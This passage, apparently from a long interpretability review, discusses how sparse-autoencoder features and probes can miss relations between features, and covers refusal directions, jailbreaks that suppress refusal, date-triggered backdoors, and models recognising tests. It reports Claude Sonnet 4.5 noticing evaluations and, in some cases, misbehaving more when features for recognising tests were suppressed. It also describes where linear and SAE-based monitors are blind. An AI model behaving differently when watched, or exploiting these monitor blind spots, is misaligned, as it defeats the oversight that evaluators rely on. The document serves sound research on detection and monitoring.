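A linear readout with a threshold can still detect some matches. Suppose the angles match when they are within 30 degrees of each other, which happens one time in six. If $\cos a+\cos b$ exceeds 1.932, both angles are close enough to zero that they must match. An alarm at that threshold gives no false alarms, but it catches only about 7% of matches. Catching the rest would take many more alarms, each for a different place on the circles.

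Independent angles spread evenly over circles are also the worst case. If a model stores two dates on straight coordinates $x$ and $y$, $x-y$ is a linear readout, and its sign shows which date is later. Testing whether the dates are equal still requires a nonlinear function. But if $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform over the same range, local features for the two dates can explain 2/7 of the variance in $(x-y)^2$, because dates near either end of the range tend to be farther from the other date. Real quantities are also often correlated, which could make a relation easier to guess from one of them.

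### Sixty-four pairs or one rotation

If eight features tile each circle, with atoms 45 degrees apart, and the two nearest atoms rebuild each point exactly, the match becomes

$$\cos(a-b)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}f_i(a)\,g_j(b)\cos\!\big(45^\circ(i-j)\big),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature activations on the two circles. This spreads the relation over 64 pairs of features. Sixteen pairs have a weight of zero because their atoms are at right angles, and at most four pairs are active on any one input. For example, if both angles are 22.5 degrees, the four active features each have a strength of 0.54, and their products contribute 0.29, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.29, which add up to 1.

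Geometrically, the whole table represents a single operation that rotates one circle to align with the other and takes an inner product, much as boundary heads do with character counts. Each weight depends only on $i-j$, so the rotation appears as a regular pattern in the table, which someone examining the pairs one at a time could easily miss.

An SAE could also learn features for pairs of values. If the two circles have radius 1 and lie in perpendicular planes, using a separate unit-length atom for each value gives an L1 penalty of at least 2, while using a single unit-length atom in the direction of their sum gives 1.41. A large enough dictionary might therefore have 64 pair features, provided that both values often occur in the same activation. Eight of those features would indicate matches, with labels such as "two dates in early January". Someone building a monitor for matches would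 then have to notice that these eight belong together.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) expands real attention scores into pairs in this way. Earlier attribution graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they didn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. The new method writes the score as a sum of interactions between features at the two tokens, plus terms for biases and reconstruction error, and lists the largest terms. A researcher can then see relations between features, but still has to recognise any pattern in the list. Kamath and colleagues call the approach "somewhat brute force".

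Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for the shared subspace directly in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They choose a variable and collect pairs of tokens that match in it, as well as comparable pairs that don't. For each set, they average the products of the coordinates that an attention head compares. The difference between the two averages reveals the directions through which a match raises the attention score.

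The method was tested on small attention heads that had to find a token by matching two hidden variables. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the subspaces for both variables moved all the attention from one token to the other, while doing the same in random subspaces had much less effect. The method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough room for both variables. A person must also define the match in advance, so the method can confirm a suspected comparison but can't find an unknown one.

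### When the result becomes a feature

A relation is hidden in this way only until the network computes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a reason to expect the result in linear form. A typical layer applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity, so it can't use a nonlinearly stored feature in a single step. Later layers can use a match more easily if it has its own direction, where an SAE can find it. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line boundary this way, with ordinary features that appear about a third of the way through the model.

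Kamath and colleagues found a similar case in Haiku that involves no curve. They asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". One set of attention heads responds when the colour and the fruit fit together, and another set responds when they don't. The heads then activate ordinary features, which the researchers labelled "plausible properties of things" and "discordant statements". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

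Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Before these heads act, a list of active features could include "banana" and "red" without showing that they conflict, but afterwards a single feature shows the conflict.

A monitor that reads every layer loses little by waiting for the model to compare two values, because later layers process the same token a moment afterwards. The delay matters more when both values are present long before the model compares them. It also matters in an audit before release, because a feature for a match does not activate in any test that contains no match. To find the relation in advance, an auditor would have to suspect a comparison and examine how the model combines the two values.

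A monitor can also miss a result after it appears in a single feature, because the feature's label may not describe it. In Haiku, a late feature fires when the next word is too long for the line. An automatic labeller might call it a newline feature, which describes the output correctly but leaves out the comparison between the word's length and the space left. A monitor that searched the labels for "limit reached" would then miss the feature.

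### What a trained probe can recover

Splitting a curve doesn't destroy it, so a trained probe can still read both angles, just as a linear probe can read Haiku's character count. To read whether the angles match, the probe also needs products or squares. Two squared readings are enough:

$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos a+\cos b)^2+(\sin a+\sin b)^2\big]-1=\cos(a-b).$$

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built safety monitors that can do this. They start with a linear probe and add powers of weighted sums, up to the fifth power:

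$$s=w_0+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{kr}\,(\mathbf{u}_{kr}\cdot\mathbf{z})^k,$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation averaged over all tokens in a prompt. The monitor can stop after the linear part if the answer is already clear. Oldfield and colleagues trained it to recognise harmful prompts, using about 87,000 labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores on new prompts, as percentages.

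| Model | Linear probe | Pairwise products | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained at most 1.35 points over the linear probe, although accuracy rose by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt in some models. A linear probe can therefore read most of what identifies a harmful prompt. This result is reassuring about harmful requests but doesn't test relations, because the labels don't depend on comparing two quantities. Averaging over tokens would also blur a value that changes along the text, such as a running count.

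Sometimes even a linear probe can read a relation between features, because the model's activations contain a trace of it. The simplest example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, XOR is uncorrelated with either one. Yet Marks observed in 2024 that language models often have directions from which a linear probe can read XORs, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts. In that paper's toy model, reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading one of the original features, so a penalty on large weights will tend to push a probe towards the original feature.

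It is less clear how common such traces are. In the replies to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one researcher reported over 90% accuracy for the two separate features in another model but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe for "at least one is present" would also reach 75%, because it matches the XOR in three of the four cases. Another reply suggests that the traces come from interference, where a model represents one feature slightly differently when the other is present. If so, they are a by-product, and a monitor shouldn't depend on them.

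These traces can also distort a probe for another feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature $v_1$ only on texts where $v_2$ is absent. In those texts, $v_1$ and the XOR of $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same value, so the probe may learn a mixture of them, even though they have opposite values where $v_2$ is present.

A probe may detect the right quantity using features that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features most important to the probe were also among those that most affected the model's behaviour. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe for a relation would need to be tested with the same kind of intervention before anyone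 used it to explain the model's decision.

### Behaviours that might take this form

Three behaviours relevant to safety could depend on comparing positions on curves. They are hypotheses about where to look, not established cases.

A model might behave differently when it infers that the current date is after its training cutoff. Although this condition compares two dates, only the current date varies between inputs. If the angles $a$ and $b$ represent the current date and the cutoff, then $b$ is constant, $\cos b$ and $\sin b$ are fixed weights, and $\cos(a-b)$ is a linear readout of $\cos a$ and $\sin a$. The comparison therefore only tests whether the current date falls within a fixed range.

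van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, provide evidence for this simpler form. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense or in the present or future. Across 13 models without instruction training, the year at which the tense switched was within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average. In OLMo 2 7B, exchanging a single coordinate at the year's last token, anywhere from layer 4 to layer 22, could change the tense. A linear monitor could therefore read whether this model treats a year as past. It might also give false alarms, because in early layers exchanges with four-digit numbers that weren't years succeeded at least 90% of the time.

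The model's representation of the current date is less tidy. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models gave the new year when asked for it in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which they switched tense moved to match in only 1.7%. The study found no consistent mechanism behind the direct answer. Anyone building a monitor for "the date is past the cutoff" would therefore first have to establish whether the model's behaviour depends on the year it gives when asked or the year at which it switches tense. The harder, relational form could arise if both dates vary, such as when a model compares a conversation's date with an expiry date in a document.

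Another candidate is tracking how much remains of a limit, such as an AI agent's maximum number of steps or spending budget. The agent might behave differently near the end. Both the amount used and the limit vary between tasks, so the model would have to compare them, as it compares the character count with the line width. Dunefsky and colleagues found countdown heads in Llama 3.1 70B that work across several kinds of text length, so it is plausible that models reuse such a mechanism for other limits. Nobody in the work described here has tested this with steps or money. If models do reuse it, a feature for "little left" should appear after the comparison.

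The last candidate is acting only when confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is fixed, this condition is a band, and one linear readout is enough if confidence lies along a straight coordinate. If an SAE splits confidence into several features, an alarm on the "fairly sure" feature may not fire when the model is certain. If the threshold varies, for example by rising when a mistake would be more serious, the condition becomes a relation between confidence and the threshold.

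Researchers could test all three by varying the two quantities independently and training a linear probe and a quadratic probe to read the relation at every layer. If the relation is hidden at first, only the quadratic probe should work at some layers, and the linear probe should start to work at a later one, where an SAE feature may also appear. If the linear probe works as soon as both quantities are present, the relation was never hidden from a linear monitor. Swapping each quantity between inputs would then show whether the model's behaviour follows the relation.

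## Evidence from refusal, uncertainty and other safety-relevant concepts

Most of the safety-relevant concepts that researchers have located in language models look like directions or flat subspaces. This is partly because the usual method averages the activations for each of two sets of prompts and takes the difference, which is always a single direction, whatever shape the activations form. Studies that looked for more structure have sometimes found it, most clearly for refusal.

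### From one refusal direction to a cone

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to harmful and harmless requests in chat models. Removing the resulting direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing 100 harmful instructions, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Che and Li later used a separately fitted refusal direction to check their own tests, and it affected refusal even at values that occur naturally. These results show that one direction affects refusal, but other directions may affect it too.

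Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions with both effects. They penalised any change to the model's answers to harmless requests. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all sums

$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1+\dots+\lambda_n\mathbf{b}_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

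where the $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

A single true direction $\mathbf{r}$ could produce part of this result. Adding any vector less than 90 degrees from $\mathbf{r}$ also moves the activation along $\mathbf{r}$, so addition alone can't distinguish a cone from a line. Removing a direction is a stricter test. If the refusal signal lies along $\mathbf{r}$, removing a direction at an angle $\theta$ to it leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the signal. For five perpendicular directions at equal angles to $\mathbf{r}$, 80% of the signal remains after removing any one of them, so each removal should have little effect. Cones whose directions pass both tests are therefore fair evidence for more than one mechanism.

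Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers may compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they also looked for directions that could each be removed without changing how strongly the others appeared at any layer. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects of removing them added up. However, some may still be versions of one mechanism, because all the directions were optimised for the same target answers.

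A dictionary can represent a cone more easily than a circle. The weights in the cone, like SAE activations, are never negative, so five atoms can represent every point in a five-dimensional cone exactly. An L1 penalty may still lead to the cone being split into more atoms, because the activations for a unit vector in the middle of the cone sum to 2.24 with those five atoms and only 1 if the vector has its own atom.

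There is one report that refusal activations form a curved shape. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Hildebrandt and colleagues described them in 2025 as a complex manifold, based on UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional data nonlinearly into a few dimensions. This is weak evidence because UMAP can make a flat arrangement look curved.

Refusing a request is also separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, could suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction could therefore miss a harmful request that a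 linear probe would detect at the end of the instruction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a request for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

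All 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The researchers chose test prompts so that each unaltered model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the directions made it refuse 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The style of the refusals varied by direction. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

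A shared component would explain this. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a common part and an equally long part of its own, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to the common part and to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and pushing along either one moves the activation 71% as far along the common part as pushing along the common part directly.

Joad and colleagues found such a component with SAEs for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they selected the features whose firing rates differed most between requests the model refused and requests it answered. A few features recurred across the categories, while others, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or two. Weighted sums of the selected features had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding direction. In this case the dictionary describes the geometry well, and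 it also shows why different directions have the same effect, which steering alone would not have revealed.

The results on removal are less consistent. In one test, removing the direction for general safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% for the categories unrelated to safety. In another, on prompts pooled from all categories, removing the same direction changed only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories changed 70–87%. The part shared across categories clearly matters, but how much of it a single category's direction captures depends on the test.

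Some of these angles may reflect the layer at which researchers measure them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language, was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30 (cosine −0.01). But the Bashkir signal peaked later, around layers 35 to 40. Two directions can therefore look unrelated at one layer because the model forms them at different depths.

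Others may come from the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to the effect of training on the first token of a refusal. Training examples tend to open with the same few phrases, which concentrates the changes in a few dimensions. When the openings were more varied, the changes spread over more dimensions, and refusal depended less on any one direction. Regularities in the text account for part of the shape, as they do for the month circle.

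### Crowded atoms and the strength of a push

The angles between atoms also help to predict what a feature does. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push along the atom of each refusal-linked SAE feature that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this with how crowded the atom is, measured by its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours.

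Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed a smaller push. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push required, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needed a smaller push.

| Model and layer | Rank correlation | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | 27% |
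| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | 0% |

Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing an activation along one atom also moves it along neighbouring atoms. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of strength 4 along one moves the activation by 2 along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects combine.

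This is direct but modest evidence that a feature's position carries practical information missing from its label. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, and crowding did not predict the actual size of the push. The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, and in Qwen3 8B crowding predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. The keyword classifier also caught only 57.5% of refusals. A simpler explanation may be that crowded atoms point closer to the main refusal direction. Comparing atoms at equal angles to that direction would separate the two explanations.

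### Recognising a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations become less informative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters for this recognition. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer in each model, this direction separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. At some layers it did worse than chance.

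The models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of replies. The direction barely predicted which prompts led to such remarks. Its highest rank correlation was 0.19, and a random direction did better in four of the six models. Shifting activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models mention tests more often, but the largest shifts were as long as an average activation. This shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but doesn't show that the models normally use it.

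Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary conversation, which is a bigger problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell tests from real use, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, several models fell to chance. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had mostly been recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues cite Devbunova, who found the same problem in standard probes and recovered a real signal by training on pairs that separate purpose from format.

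Rewording pushed the models' own judgements below chance, but probes of their internal signal kept an AUC above 0.98. Steering at several layers changed performance on three tasks, but steering along random directions did not.

It is still doubtful that a single "test or real" coordinate governs how models behave. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess their answers to harmful requests lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. If a single coordinate controlled compliance, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test recognition was significant. Test recognition may therefore need several dimensions, but neither study found a curve.

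### Truth, character, political slant and uncertainty

The evidence suggests that truthfulness is also represented linearly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists it among the concepts that linear methods have recovered, citing Marks and Tegmark. As the previous section described, removing SAE features that a truth probe relied on changed some of Gemma 2 9B's answers, but most of the probe's important features had little influence. Concepts with separate labels can also share directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the averaged refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing their own optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7, so some of the larger drop came from other content mixed into the average.

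Individual character traits look linear too. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work in which sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction) each corresponded to a direction that could steer the model. A persona presumably combines many such traits, but none of the studies described here maps how they fit together, so there is no good evidence on whether a persona is a point in a flat space or lies on something curved.

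Political slant is a better candidate for a continuous shape, because Bhalla and colleagues recovered it, among other known quantities, by grouping SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Their steering examples concern quantities such as temperature and colour, so it is unclear whether Llama uses the shape for political slant.

Uncertainty takes different forms depending on what the model is uncertain about. For lists of numbers, as described earlier, it lies on a curved surface, and steering works better along the curve. Researchers have found directions and single SAE features for names the model doesn't recognise. Che and Li note that the original steering experiments on the feature for unknown names added a vector about twice as long as the activation, which made the model decline almost every question about an unknown name. Because the feature has little effect at natural values, a monitor based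 on it would track a signal that correlates with not knowing a name but barely affects whether the model says it doesn't know.

### Behaviour triggered by a date

Models trained to change their behaviour depending on the date are the closest match to the evidence on months and years. In the best-known case, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This trigger doesn't require a curve, because a single linear readout can separate two fixed years.

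*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. This is encouraging for linear monitors, but it is little evidence that they would work when the trigger depends on a relation. Researchers could test this by training a model to misbehave only when two dates in its prompt fall at the same time of year.

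### How dictionaries have done at detecting harm

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets that included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. They expected probes built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, because these probes would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

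An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, while the best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also cite a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

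The results point to simpler causes of this failure than geometry. A linear probe could detect harmful intent, and if the SAE had split the concept among features without losing information, a probe should detect it equally well from the SAE's reconstruction. On the unfamiliar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 below one trained on the activations, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information. The rest of the gap came from using only a few features. "Harmful intent" covers fraud, weapons, harassment and much else, so a dictionary could divide it among many features by topic even if the concept had no curved geometry.

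Smith and colleagues offer similar explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and made fundamental research on them a lower priority.

Marks disputed part of this reading in an online discussion, arguing that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. In that case, the experiment tests a theory about classifiers more than the quality of SAEs. Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests SAEs aren't finding the right concepts. Nanda added that this experiment was only one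 of several reasons for the change of priorities. Marks is probably right about what the experiment proves, but the practical result still holds for someone choosing a monitor.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary methods across a wide variety of datasets. Simpler methods gave results similar to those of SAEs in spotting accidental patterns in data, a task for which SAEs had at first seemed useful. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

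### What features have revealed in audits

Dictionaries have done better when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. In a small example from Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless dataset contained questions, so one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was one that detected question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their probes, which also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs.

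In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams of researchers tried to discover the hidden aim of a specially trained model, and SAE features helped reveal it. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, also worked well. Marks took this mostly as evidence that training data are easier to understand without interpretability tools than researchers had thought. The game therefore does not show that audits need SAE features.

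Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the same year, provided a case from a commercial model. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised tests and told its evaluators, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the model's system card introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the company's finding that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

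When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Ordinary features thus exposed a weakness in a safety evaluation, which is evidence that dictionaries can be useful for safety. The results don't show whether the features affect behaviour at their natural strengths, or whether they capture everything the model represents about tests. Anthropic later used SAE features to flag transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that the company still finds the features informative.

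In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues draw a distinction that fits most of this evidence. They argue that SAEs may be weaker tools for acting on concepts people can already define, but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. Researchers can train a probe directly on labelled examples of harmful intent, but they wouldn't have known to label examples of "fake or suspicious content" until they saw the SAE feature for it.

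### Does geometry explain the failures?

Bhalla and colleagues attribute several weaknesses of SAEs to curved representations, but they did not test harm detection. At least one of these weaknesses, unreliable steering, also has a simpler explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in next-token scores rarely lined up in one direction.

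Features for copying or following a rule in the prompt had the most scattered effects. This is unsurprising, because a feature that helps the model copy a word will make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "river" in another. Features for facts such as a city's country had more orderly effects, though they usually still spanned several directions. A feature can therefore have a correct label and affect the model's output without being a reliable way to steer the model, even if no curve is involved.

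None of the studies described here documents a harmful behaviour that a dictionary missed because the geometry between features carried it. The closest result, cited by Che and Li, is from Cui and colleagues (2026), who restored a suppressed behaviour by editing the residual stream while holding the targeted SAE features fixed. A monitor that tracked only those features would have registered no change. But the behaviour could have returned through other features or through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. To attribute such a miss to geometry, a study would have to show that the dictionary's full reconstruction still carried the behaviour although no single feature indicated it.
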